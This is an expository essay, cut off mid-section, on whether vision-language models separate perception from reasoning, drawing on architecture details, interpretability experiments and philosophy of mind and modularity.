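# Is a multimodal model one system, or a perceptual module coupled to a reasoner?

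## How vision-language models are built, and the question about their parts

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. Most VLMs are built from two separately trained networks: a vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of vectors, and a language model, which continues a text. Engineers connect the two and then train them further in combination. It is an open question whether the finished model still has separate parts for perception and reasoning. Recognizing kinds of objects, such as herons or buses, is a convenient test case because naming a bird looks like perception, while knowing what it eats does not.

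### From a photograph to an answer

A user might give Qwen3.5-9B a photograph of a heron, 448 pixels on each side, and ask, "Does this bird eat fish?" Qwen3.5-9B is a 2026 model that anyone can download, with about nine billion weights (the numbers that training sets). Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, publishes a configuration file with it that gives the size of the vectors at each step of processing.

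The model first cuts the photograph into square patches 16 pixels wide. Twenty-eight fit along each side, which makes 784 patches of 768 colour values each (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours). The vision encoder turns every patch into a vector of 1,152 numbers and passes the 784 vectors through 27 layers. The encoder is a transformer, a network whose layers combine attention, through which each position takes in information from other positions, with a feed-forward step that works on each position alone. By the last layer, the vector for a patch on the beak also reflects the neck and the water around it.

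The information in those vectors depends on how the encoder was trained. The encoder in Qwen3-VL, the model described above, started out as SigLIP-2, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). SigLIP and the older CLIP were both trained on captioned images to make the vector for each image more similar to the vector for its own caption and less similar to those for other captions. Text has therefore shaped the encoder before it is connected to a language model, and this seems to help. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compared a language-aligned encoder with DINOv3, an encoder that excels at purely visual tasks, each with 300 million weights. DINOv3 learned slowly once it was connected to a language model.

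The projector, a small network, then maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's space. It merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one vector of 4,096 numbers, so 784 patches become 196 visual tokens. Designers choose the number of visual tokens. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an 896-pixel image into 4,096 patches, averages them down to 256 and applies one linear map, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes.

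The language backbone, the large transformer that writes the answer, then receives the 196 visual tokens followed by the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words) as one sequence. Each token is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and all of them pass through the same 32 layers. In the standard arrangement, a token cannot attend to later tokens, so the question's tokens can draw on the image, but the visual tokens cannot draw on the question. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score for each of the 248,320 entries in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If "Yes" is the most probable, the answer starts with "Yes", and the model repeats the procedure for the next token.

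*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, writes an ordinary language model as a product of conditional probabilities. A vision-language model also conditions each text token on the visual tokens, v, so each factor becomes p(tᵢ | v, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). This expression does not separate recognizing the bird ("this is a heron") from knowing what it eats ("herons eat fish"). When asked whether the bird in a picture eats fish, the model can answer "Yes" without producing the word "heron".

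### Three designs, and where a line could go

In an adapter model, engineers join a pretrained encoder to a language backbone through a projector, as in the walk-through above. The projector is the natural place to draw a line between seeing and reasoning, because everything before it depends only on the pixels. The encoder produces the same 196 vectors whether the question is about the heron's diet or the colour of the water. The line is harder to draw in Qwen3-VL, which uses a technique called DeepStack to take features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and add them to the vectors in the first three layers of the backbone, so the image enters at four places. Qwen3.5-9B does not use DeepStack.

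Cross-attention models keep the visual vectors out of the backbone's sequence. Text tokens instead draw on the image through extra attention layers inside the backbone. Flamingo is the best-known early example. *CASA* (2025) points out that the image vectors skip the backbone's feed-forward layers and do not change from one layer to the next. Of the three designs, this one separates the visual module from the backbone most clearly, since the backbone can use the visual vectors but cannot rework them. However, visual information enters the backbone at many depths, and the text positions may do further visual processing on it.

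In joint training, the backbone learns from both images and text from the start of pretraining or from early in it. This changes the training schedule more than the architecture. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement describes the series as natively multimodal through "early text-vision fusion", but it also refers to vision and language components, and the 9B model has an encoder and a merging step, like any adapter model. On paper, the line between perceptual module and reasoner can therefore still be drawn in the same place.

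Some jointly trained models have no vision encoder. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), most of Google's Gemma 4 models have one, with 150 or 550 million weights, but the "unified" 12B model does not. In a model without an encoder, any boundary between perception and reasoning must lie within the backbone. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) looked for such a boundary by corrupting the vectors at the image positions, layer by layer. The output of Gemma 4 12B depended strongly on those vectors through layer 22, near the middle of the network. In Chameleon, another model without a conventional encoder, the output began to recover across layers 8 to 11. The paper interprets the earlier layers as an implicit encoder. Its interventions show that the output depends on the image positions up to that depth, but whether those layers are sufficient for perception remains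 untested.

### Training stages and frozen weights

Training compares the model's predicted text with the correct text and adjusts each weight a little to reduce the error. Engineers can freeze some of the weights, which means training leaves them unchanged. Which parts are frozen, and when, matters here because a frozen encoder cannot learn to do any of the reasoning and a frozen backbone cannot learn anything about images.

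LLaVA-1.5, an influential open adapter model, is trained in two stages. The first trains only the projector, on 558,000 image-text pairs. The second trains the projector and backbone together, on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The encoder stays frozen in both stages. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) reuses this recipe to compare encoders.

Larger recent models usually train all their weights after a short warm-up. Qwen3-VL's first stage trains only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens. Three further stages train all the weights on roughly 2.1 trillion tokens in total, so freezing protects the original division of labour between the vision encoder and the language backbone for about three per cent of pretraining. The model then goes through fine-tuning on long worked solutions, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning. Keye-VL-2.0, from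 the Chinese company Kuaishou, follows the same order. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the warm-up lets the projector learn to produce vectors the backbone can use without disturbing what either large network has already learned.

There is no settled rule about which parts to train at each stage, though. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained all parameters from the first stage, with separate learning rates for the encoder, projector and backbone, and included text-only data to preserve the model's language abilities. Google kept the Gemma 4 encoders frozen during pretraining. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports that comparisons of frozen and unfrozen encoders in models of this type have given mixed results.

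*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a projector with 50 million weights connects an encoder with 400 million to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion. Training only the projector was enough to give the language model some visual abilities. The paper also notes that most current VLMs update the encoder and language model together, and that the projector-only method has historically performed worse.

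### Two views of the trained model

According to the two-part view, a trained VLM contains a perceptual part and a reasoning part with distinct functions. For the heron, the first would output something like "heron, standing in water", and the second would supply the fact, learned largely from text, that herons eat fish. Much of the field's vocabulary fits this view. Vo calls the language model the main "reasoning engine" working over visual embeddings. The survey *From Perception to Cognition* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the abilities of these models into "two distinct yet interconnected layers". The GLM-5.2 experiment also supports the view, since a backbone that had never trained on images could use an encoder's output through a projector less than 0.01% of the backbone's size. But because the backbone had never trained on images, training could not have disturbed the division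 in that model.

The one-system view holds that perception and reasoning in a trained VLM can't be assigned to separable parts. The same layers, with the same weights, process both visual tokens and words. The model might begin to recognize the heron in the encoder and finish halfway up the backbone, using what it has learned from text about water birds. Vo's textbook allows for this view too, since it also describes a VLM as reasoning over a "shared hidden representation of the world".

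The survey's definitions make it awkward to put the boundary between perception and reasoning at the projector. Zhou and colleagues count aligning visual information with the question as part of perception. In an adapter model the encoder runs without access to the question, so perception in their sense must continue inside the backbone. A defender of the two-part view can accept this and place the boundary inside the backbone. The one-system view, for its part, does not require every weight to take part in everything the model does.

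The diagram shows which vectors go where but not what the weights do to them, so we can't answer the question from it. When all the weights are trained together, an error in the answer about the heron changes the encoder, projector and backbone at once, and no term in the training objective confines the naming of birds to one of them. The encoder could learn to produce vectors from which the backbone can read "eats fish" almost directly. Early backbone layers can also take over visual analysis that the encoder does badly.

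A component's origin, like its place on the diagram, is an unreliable guide to what it does. The vision encoder of *Penguin-VL* (2026) started as Qwen3-0.6B, a text-only language model, and further training adapted it to process images.

The visual information that reaches the backbone also varies with the design. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) tried to reconstruct short printed codes from visual tokens alone. It recovered 42 of 48 exactly from a Gemma 4 model without an encoder and 46 of 48 from Fuyu, which also has none. It recovered none from Qwen3-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-1.5, which all have encoders, although their tokens still revealed where the code was. The paper concludes that the encoder separates locating text from reading it. That seems too strong for Qwen3-VL, whose training includes a great deal of text recognition. The letters must reach its backbone in some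 form, perhaps one that this reconstruction method could not decode, or perhaps through the DeepStack routes.

### Tools for looking inside

Researchers study what the weights do by measuring internal vectors or altering them. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to test what information they carry. If a probe can tell herons from storks using the 196 visual tokens, the tokens contain that distinction, though the model may not use it. The logit lens, which needs no extra training, treats a vector from an intermediate layer as if it were the final output. Researchers can then check whether "heron" already scores highly at, say, layer 15.

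Ablation removes or overwrites a component's output to see what the model can no longer do. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, set the three extra DeepStack inputs of Qwen3-VL-8B to zero, which lowered accuracy on questions about object attributes by only 0.3 percentage points. A component that affects the model's answers can still seem dispensable in such a test if another compensates for its loss. In the 32B version of the model, extra inputs carrying a conflicting stripe pattern switched 20 per cent of answers when the main image was clean and 81 per cent when it was slightly blurred.

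In activation patching, the experimenter replaces an internal activation with the one from another input and measures the change in the output. Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph, such as turning a red bus blue, and computed the visual features of both versions. If vₐ is a feature vector from the original and v_b is its counterpart from the recoloured photograph, the patched vector is vₐ + k(v_b − vₐ), so k = 0 keeps the original and k = 1 replaces it with v_b. They patched the main input and the extra inputs separately, over 128 such edits, and asked the model for the object's colour. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, patching the main input changed 65 to 74 per cent of the answers and patching the extra inputs changed none. In the original DeepStack model, patching the extra inputs changed 63 per cent of the answers and patching the main input changed 5 per cent. The original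 DeepStack feeds its extra inputs from a higher-resolution view, but both designs send visual tokens in at the bottom and again at deeper layers, and nobody could have predicted the opposite results from the diagram. Colour is also easier to isolate than an object's kind, so these numbers do not carry over to identifying herons.

Attention knockout blocks information from passing between chosen positions, for example by preventing the word "bird" from drawing on the visual tokens that cover the heron. If the answer stays the same, the information took another route. The method suits layers with ordinary attention, where each pair of positions has its own link that can be cut. Only eight of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 use linear attention, which carries forward a running summary of the sequence.

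Finally, a circuit is a small set of components, such as attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), that is enough to produce most of a model's performance on one task. Finding one usually takes many rounds of ablation and patching. If a model used one circuit to name the bird and another to recall its diet, and the two shared few components, that would favour the two-part view, wherever in the network the circuits were.

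## What makes something a separate part of a trained network

Two circuits in a model, such as one for naming a bird and one for recalling its diet, could share a few components or most of them. Researchers have not agreed on how much overlap makes two parts one, and they use the word "part" in different senses. The vision encoder of an adapter model is a part by construction, because engineers trained it separately and then attached it. A part by location is a set of layers, attention heads or neurons that one can point to in the finished model. A part by function does one job and can fail at it while the rest of the model keeps working.

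These senses can pick out different things. Penguin-VL's vision encoder, for instance, began as a language model. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) follow the vision scientist David Marr in distinguishing the task a system performs, the procedure it follows and the physical components that carry it out. A cash register's task is addition, but it may use decimal or binary numerals, and gears or chips. Similarly, a VLM could recognize and reason in separate steps while using the same neurons for both.

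### Strong links within parts, weak links between them

Some systems have parts because their components affect close neighbours far more than they affect anything else. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called such systems nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short period and depends on them only in aggregate over a long one.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulating walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room even out in hours, while the rooms take days to do the same. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference. If we put these rates in a table with the cubicles ordered by room, the large values form square blocks along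 the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is at most some small number ε. Once a room has evened out, a single temperature is enough to describe its effect on the rest of the building.

An adapter model fits this description only loosely. In a similar table of how strongly each component influences the others while the model answers one question, the entries from the encoder to the backbone are large and the entries from the backbone to the encoder are zero. Only the encoder is therefore independent of the other during that pass. The backbone may also depend on more than the encoder's aggregate behaviour. In the heron example, the projector passes on 196 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, a total of 802,816, while the photograph has only 602,112 colour values. The connection is wide enough to carry a great deal of detail about the picture. Near-decomposability is also a matter of degree,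 because the definition doesn't fix how small ε must be.

### Belonging to a mechanism

In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a criterion based on how neuroscientists experiment, which he called mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it and then revise it. In the original version, a component's activity belongs to the mechanism for something a system does if:

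- the component is part of the system;
- some change to the component's activity changes what the system does; and
- some change to what the system does changes the component's activity.

Craver offered these conditions as sufficient but not necessary, so a component that fails one of them may still belong to the mechanism.

Critics argued that the last condition is incoherent because a component's activity is part of what the system does, so a change in that activity can't be an effect of changing the whole. Craver and colleagues agree that wholes do not act on their own parts, and they intervene on the mechanism's input instead. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when someone taps it on the head. An experimenter can tap the head and record from a touch-sensitive neuron, block the neuron and tap again, or stimulate the neuron without a tap. The neuron lies causally between the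 tap and the retreat if it responds to the tap, blocking it prevents the retreat, and stimulating it causes a retreat.

A researcher can record the output of an attention head in a vision-language model as it processes a photograph of a heron, and can ablate that head. The researcher can also patch the recorded output into a pass over a photograph of a bus to see whether the model outputs "heron".

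Craver and colleagues add that the activity in these experiments must match in kind and in range. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, while extreme stimulation can kill it, and we can't learn how the worm responds to a brush from the second effect. Ablating an attention head can break this rule. If no real photograph ever drives the attention head's output to zero, a model that fails when a researcher sets that output to zero may be reacting to an abnormal input.

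Mutual manipulability can show that a component belongs to one mechanism, but the component may belong to others as well. The last layer of a language backbone, for example, would pass the test for nearly everything the model does. To find separate parts, researchers have to compare at least two abilities.

### Damaging one ability and sparing another

Neuropsychologists make this comparison by looking for brain injuries that impair one ability and spare another. A single injury of this kind is weak evidence that the two abilities depend on separate parts. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, cites Karl Lashley's finding that damage to more than 15 per cent of a rat's cortex, wherever it was, seriously disturbed the rat's ability to run a complex maze, while damage to as much as half of the cortex did not affect performance in a simpler one. Neither maze depended on its own region of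 cortex, but a rat that had lost 30 per cent could fail in the complex maze and succeed in the simpler one because the complex maze required more intact cortex.

In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for double dissociations, in which one patient performs normally on task I and poorly on task II, while another patient, with damage in a different place, shows the reverse. If task II were merely easier to disrupt, the second patient should have trouble with it too. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped the requirement that the damage be in different places, so their version is evidence about function but not about location.

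Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives an example from reading. Patient KT could read all regular words and invented words but only 47 per cent of irregular words. Patient WB could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Some researchers concluded that readers have one route for looking up whole words and another for applying spelling rules. Others explained the same results with modules that work one after the other, so researchers who accept two modules can still disagree about how they are connected.

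The method is easier to apply to networks than to people. Neuropsychologists have to assume that the two patients' minds were organized the same way before their injuries and did not reorganize much afterward. A researcher can damage a network in one place, restore it exactly and then damage it in another, and its weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it.

Even so, a double dissociation does not prove that there are two modules. Davies describes the step from dissociation to modules as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can overturn. According to Bullinaria, the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice listed in 1988 several systems that can produce double dissociations without having modules, including topographic maps, overlapping processing regions and coupled systems. In a topographic map, neighbouring cells handle neighbouring stimuli, so damage at opposite ends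 will impair responses to different stimuli, although the whole map does one job.

Another explanation is a resource artefact, in which two tasks draw on one resource in different ways. Suppose a lightly damaged model scores 90 per cent on naming and 70 on reasoning, while a heavily damaged one scores 20 and 50. This looks like a double dissociation because the first model is better at naming than reasoning, and the second is better at reasoning than naming. But the lightly damaged model does better on both tasks, so a single resource that naming needs more of could explain all four scores. To rule this out, one kind of damage must leave the model with a higher naming score than the other kind does, but a lower reasoning score.

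Researchers also disagree about whether networks that spread their processing over all their neurons can produce double dissociations. In *Can double dissociation uncover the modularity of cognitive processes?*, Ganis and Chater (1991) argued that they can, with no modularity at all. Bullinaria attributes the results of some early simulations to networks so small that single neurons acted as modules. He argues that larger distributed networks produce only single dissociations if the experimenter controls for how often each item occurs in training. Without that control, general damage can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones, because frequency and regularity both make an item harder to lose. A VLM study could make the same mistake by testing perception with common birds and reasoning with rare facts.

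### Parts that no neuron belongs to

Researchers can also miss a dissociation by damaging the wrong thing. Suppose a network stores two signals, a = 3 and b = 1, in two neurons:

n₁ = (a + b)/√2 ≈ 2.83

n₂ = (a − b)/√2 ≈ 1.41

Later layers recover the signals a and b from the activations of two neurons, n₁ and n₂, by computing a = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and b = (n₁ − n₂)/√2. In this example, a is 3 and b is 1. Setting n₁ to zero changes the readouts to 1 and −1, and setting n₂ to zero changes both to 2. Ablating either neuron therefore damages both signals.

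However, we can plot the activity of the two neurons as a point on a plane. Signal a lies along the direction (1, 1)/√2, and b lies at right angles to it, along (1, −1)/√2. To remove a's direction, we subtract 3 × (1, 1)/√2 from the activity, which leaves about (0.71, −0.71). The readout for a is now 0, and the readout for b is still 1. Removing b's direction instead sets the readout for b to 0 and leaves a at 3, so the two signals doubly dissociate even though each neuron carries both.

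Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this idea into a general method. They write the activity of one layer as a vector h, with one entry per neuron, and look for a matrix Q that sorts it into three blocks:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The block z_A should hold what function A needs, z_B what function B needs, and z_res everything else. In the toy case, the rows of Q are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so z = (3, 1) and z_res is empty.

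Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity by how much freedom Q has. At the unit level, Q can only reorder the neurons, so each neuron belongs to one block. At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate the axes but must preserve lengths and angles (QᵀQ = I). At the linear level, Q can also stretch and skew the space, but it must remain invertible and its condition number (the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest) must stay below a limit. Each level includes the one before it. The toy network is modular at the orthogonal level but not at the unit level. If the directions for a and b had met at 60 degrees, only a linear map could have given each signal its own block.

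To test a split in a recurrent network, which updates the same neurons at every time step, they set z_A to zero at each step, convert z back to neural activity with Q⁻¹ and measure accuracy on both tasks. They then do the same with z_B. If s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks they meant to impair, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops on the tasks they meant to spare, the double dissociation index is

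DDI = max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂)).

The index is positive only if the smaller intended drop exceeds the larger unintended one. In one experiment, ten recurrent networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, and averaged 87.2 per cent accuracy on each task. Removing the motion block cut accuracy to 50.8 per cent for motion and 83.6 per cent for colour. Removing the colour block cut it to 55.8 per cent for colour and 84.6 per cent for motion. These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing between two answers gives 50 per cent accuracy, so the index could not have been much above 0.37. Splits at the unit and orthogonal levels scored close to zero.

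The experiment also showed that a network can carry information without depending on it. A single direction in the activity accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the strength of the motion signal, yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5 percentage points. A successful probe on a VLM could likewise be reading a direction that the model does not depend on.

### The same tasks in two networks

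In their main experiment, Saha and colleagues trained two versions of a 256-neuron recurrent network on the same 11 tasks. The versions differed in the function that converts a neuron's summed input into its output. One used softplus, whose outputs are always positive, and the other used tanh, whose outputs range from −1 to 1. Both networks scored above 95 per cent on every task.

They then compared two tasks that have no computational steps in common. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. In the softplus network, the activity of 74 per cent of the neurons varied at least three times as much during one task as during the other. In the tanh network, only 30 per cent were this specialized. The double dissociation index differed accordingly:

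| Freedom of the map | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit level | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Two functions can be separable even when they do not have separate locations in a network. Neither network was built with separate parts. In the softplus network, each task relies largely on its own set of neurons, so the functions have separate locations. In the tanh network they do not, and even a search for the best assignment of neurons to tasks raised the index only to 0.08. Researchers who damaged neurons in the tanh network would conclude that it had no parts, but they could still damage either function separately by removing the right directions.

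The separation is weaker in the tanh network than in the softplus network. A response within 36 degrees of the target counted as correct, so random responses would score about 20 per cent, which puts the index's practical ceiling near 0.8. The softplus network comes close to this ceiling, while the tanh network reaches little more than half of it. In the softplus column, the best linear map found scored 0.70, below the 0.73 of the best orthogonal map. Since every orthogonal map is also linear, the search must have missed a better linear map.

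### Retrieval instead of ablation

Saha and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary vision and language models, where the evidence is weaker. They tested the blocks by retrieval, looking up an item's nearest neighbours in each block and checking what those neighbours have in common. They write in their abstract that content and style in images, and grammar and meaning in sentences, dissociate "under subspace ablation", but in these experiments they did not remove a subspace and measure which ability the model lost.

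For images, the researchers repainted photographs in the styles of different paintings and learned one block for content (the objects, shapes and layout) and one for style. In each block, they measured how often an image's 99 nearest neighbours shared its style or its content. With a linear map, the style block of Swin-Base, a vision transformer, had 16 times as many style matches as the content block, and the content block had about five times as many content matches as the style block. When the map could only reorder neurons, both ratios were close to 1. They were also close to 1 in ResNets, an older family of vision networks, even with a linear map.

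The language results followed the same pattern in three text-only models with 160 million to 1.5 billion weights. In Pythia 410M, the meaning block was only 6 per cent as accurate as the grammar block at finding a sentence with the same structure when a linear map was used, compared with 67 per cent with reordering alone.

The retrieval results show that a simple map can separate two kinds of information, but the motion experiment showed that a model may depend very little on information that is easy to read out. As a next step, Saha and colleagues propose removing the content block to see whether the model stops recognizing objects but can still judge texture. Even a positive result would only separate one kind of perception from another, and none of these models is a VLM.

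### Whether a flexible map can find parts anywhere

A matrix for 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable entries, so it might produce a split that has little to do with how the network works. The limit on the condition number is one safeguard, since it caps how much the map can magnify a tiny difference. But the limit was loose in some of the vision experiments, where the condition number reached about 10,000. Saha and colleagues also tested the recurrent networks on 500 trials per task that they had not used to fit the map, which guards against a split that fits only the original data.

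Random baselines are a more direct check. For each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues generated 100 random maps with the same stretches as the learned map but different orientations. The index averaged 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.261 for the learned maps. They also refitted the maps after shuffling the correct answers, so that the search had the same freedom but no real structure to find, and the index averaged 0.010. In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels reduced retrieval to chance.

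The method also fails to separate abilities that should not be separable. One of the 11 tasks is a version of the stronger-stimulus task with a delay between the two stimuli, which requires the same comparison plus memory. Even with the most favourable linear settings, the index for the two versions was 0.052 in the softplus network and 0.000 in the tanh network. In a test with handwritten digits, the method could not separate the content of an image from the digit it showed, because anything that identifies the exact image also identifies the digit.

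These controls are good evidence that the splits reflect something in the networks, but they do not show that a network has only the two parts a researcher looked for. The researcher chooses functions A and B, and the same network might split just as well between many other pairs. If naming birds separates from naming vehicles as cleanly as perception separates from reasoning, the split between perception and reasoning is no evidence of a special boundary. In the motion-and-colour networks, removing the remaining block cut accuracy to about 72 per cent on both tasks, so the two functions also shared something that neither of their own blocks contained.

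### Four tests for a vision-language model

The exchange test follows from near-decomposability. A researcher replaces one component with a separately trained one, keeps the rest fixed and checks which abilities survive. If the model still works, the fixed components need only what passes through the connection, and more than one component can supply it. But perception may still continue past the connection, because a backbone could accept vectors from several encoders and finish the recognition itself each time. Failure is also ambiguous. In the toy case, a readout built for n₁ and n₂ would give wrong answers if the replacement network stored the same two signals along different directions. Training a new projector can correct this mismatch, but with more training the projector may take over more of the recognition.

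The location test uses mutual manipulability to look for layers, heads or neurons that lie causally between the image and the naming of the object. If a small set passes, the model uses visual information there, but researchers still need to check whether reasoning uses the same components. If they find no such set, recognition may still be a separate function, as the two tasks were in the tanh network.

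The dissociation test requires damage that impairs recognition and spares reasoning, and other damage that does the reverse. "Does this bird eat fish?" is a poor test of reasoning because answering it normally means recognizing the bird, so damage to recognition will lower the score however the model is organized. The delayed version of the stronger-stimulus task failed to separate for a similar reason. A fairer comparison would pair a written question, such as "Do herons eat fish?", with a visual one that requires no facts about diet, such as whether two photographs show the same kind of bird. The tasks should be similar in difficulty and in how often their content appeared in training. A double dissociation would then show that the two functions can fail separately, though not that they occupy different places. If damage to neurons or layers produces no double dissociation, researchers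 still have to test directions.

The encapsulation test is used to find out whether recognition can draw on information held elsewhere in the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor treated encapsulation as a mark of a mental module. A researcher keeps the picture fixed, changes the question or the accompanying text, and checks whether recognition changes. The encoder of an adapter model never receives the question, so the test is informative mainly about the backbone. If recognition there changes, it is open to other information, but it could still be a separate part. Simon counted the departments of an organization as subsystems even though employees of different departments deal with one another, and Davies notes that the modules of cognitive neuropsychology need only be somewhat independent. If recognition stays the same, it may be encapsulated, or the new text may have been too weak to change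 it.

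## What it takes to recognise a kind of object

Researchers have to decide what counts as recognition before they can check whether new text changes it. People use the word for at least four abilities. A model can tell herons from other things if it responds differently to a heron than to a stork or a post in the water. It can group herons if it treats a new one, perhaps in flight or partly behind reeds, as the same kind of thing as the herons in its training data. It can name them if it produces the word "heron". It can reason about them if it can infer that a heron eats fish, or that a bird with a short neck isn't a heron.

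Children may not acquire these abilities together. *first thoughts* (2020), a commentary on the psychologist Jean Mandler's work, describes her view that children may form their first concepts after they can already tell categories apart by sight. The word "concept" also covers several abilities. According to the entry *Concepts* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers who study animals often ask only whether behaviour generalizes across a category, which is grouping. Other researchers also require processing that goes beyond perception, which is closer to inference.

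### Which abilities each network has

A vision encoder alone has at most the first two abilities. If its vectors for herons lie close together and far from its vectors for storks, a probe can sort new photographs of the two birds. But the probe sets the boundary between them, and the probe's designer supplies the names.

CLIP comes closer to naming because it also has a text encoder. To classify a photograph, it compares the image vector v with a text vector tₖ for each name k on a list, and picks the name with the highest cosine similarity:

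name = argmaxₖ (v · tₖ) / (‖v‖ ‖tₖ‖)

If an image's similarity is 0.31 to "heron", 0.28 to "stork" and 0.09 to "bus", CLIP picks "heron". Someone has to write this list of labels. If it included "a bird that eats fish", CLIP might match the image to that phrase too, because captions can link the look of a heron with fishing. But CLIP has no procedure for combining the fact that herons eat fish with other facts.

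A text-only language model has nearly the opposite abilities. It can answer "Do herons eat fish?" and name the bird from a written description, but it cannot take a photograph as input.

| Ability | Vision encoder alone | Language model alone | VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling herons from other things | Yes, if a probe reads its vectors | Only in written descriptions | Yes |
| Grouping new herons | Yes, if a probe draws the boundary | Only in written descriptions | Yes |
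| Naming | No | From a written description | Yes, with gaps |
| Inference | No | Yes | Yes |

The encoder often provides enough information to identify objects that the full model fails to name. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) found that VLMs classified images much less accurately than CLIP models. Changing the prompt, shortening the list of names and forcing the model to choose from the list did not fully close the gap. The VLMs contained the visual information needed to distinguish kinds of object, but they could not use it to name them until they were trained on enough classification data, after which they matched CLIP. The paper therefore attributes the gap to the training data.

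Newer models had not entirely closed the gap. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the best model tested, Qwen2-VL-Chat, scored 4.6 points below its own encoder, DFN-CLIP. VLMs with similar scores on general questions about images also differed widely in how well they classified closely related kinds of object. Qwen2-VL dates from 2024, so the gap may be smaller in current models.

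CLIP's accuracy is a useful guide to the accuracy of a VLM that uses its image encoder, but it isn't a strict limit, although some researchers treat it as one. *African or European Swallow?* (2024) found that CLIP's mistakes tended to carry over to the VLM. But CLIP's score also depends on its text encoder, and CLIP compresses the picture into one vector, while a VLM's backbone usually receives many. The backbone could therefore learn to distinguish two swallows that CLIP's own procedure confuses.

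### Whether perception delivers kinds

When someone glances at a heron and knows what it is, vision may represent the bird as a heron, or it may represent only a tall grey shape, which the person then judges to be a heron. Philosophers disagree about which happens. This matters for the test case because, if perception stops at shapes and colours, naming the bird belongs to the reasoning side of a two-part model.

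On Jerry Fodor's account, perception can recognise some kinds of object. In 1983 he argued that vision is an encapsulated module, fast and automatic, with "shallow" outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that "shallow" seems to mean that the outputs take little computation and are not very specific. A module for recognising objects could output DOG or CHAIR but not PROTON. DOG and CHAIR are basic-level concepts, which are intermediate in specificity, as DOG is between ANIMAL and POODLE. The basic level for a heron is probably BIRD, so even on Fodor's account vision might output BIRD and leave HERON to later processing.

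Eric Mandelbaum defends a similar view in *Seeing and Conceptualizing* (2018). One of his arguments is that the outputs of vision have to guide action and enter into reasoning, and reasoning uses concepts. If the outputs weren't conceptual, another process would have to translate them. Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, also sees an advantage in conceptual outputs because thought can use them immediately. This makes conceptual outputs convenient, but it does not show that human vision produces them. The argument is weaker still for a VLM, because the projector already does the translation and is fairly small.

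Mandelbaum also appeals to speed. People can identify the basic-level category of a picture shown for only 13 milliseconds before another image masks it, and he thinks categorizing within perception best explains this. But 13 milliseconds is how long the picture is visible, not how long the brain takes to process it. Neural signs of categorization appear about 150 milliseconds after a picture does, which may leave time for a very quick judgement.

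Susanna Siegel (2006), in *Which Properties are Represented in Perception?*, uses what experience is like to argue that perception can represent high-level properties, such as kinds. She compares a person's experience of the same forest before and after learning to recognize pine trees. She holds that the visual experience itself changes, not merely the person's beliefs, and that the later experience represents the trees as pines.

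The notes *scope of content properties* (2009) challenge the last step by arguing that the later experience may represent the trees as belonging together without representing them as pines. Other critics say that the person has learned the characteristic shape of a pine. Siegel's defenders can answer that a sapling and an old tree have different shapes, but a critic can reply that the person has learned both. Siegel's argument starts from conscious experience, so nobody can repeat it with a VLM. The notes' objection still applies, since a network could place all the pines close together without representing the kind.

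### Categories without concepts

Ned Block thinks that vision represents some categories without using concepts. He uses "concept" to mean a representation that functions in thought and reasoning. In his book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), he argues for this view mainly through the case of infants and colour. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, a critical reply, sets out his argument in two premises.

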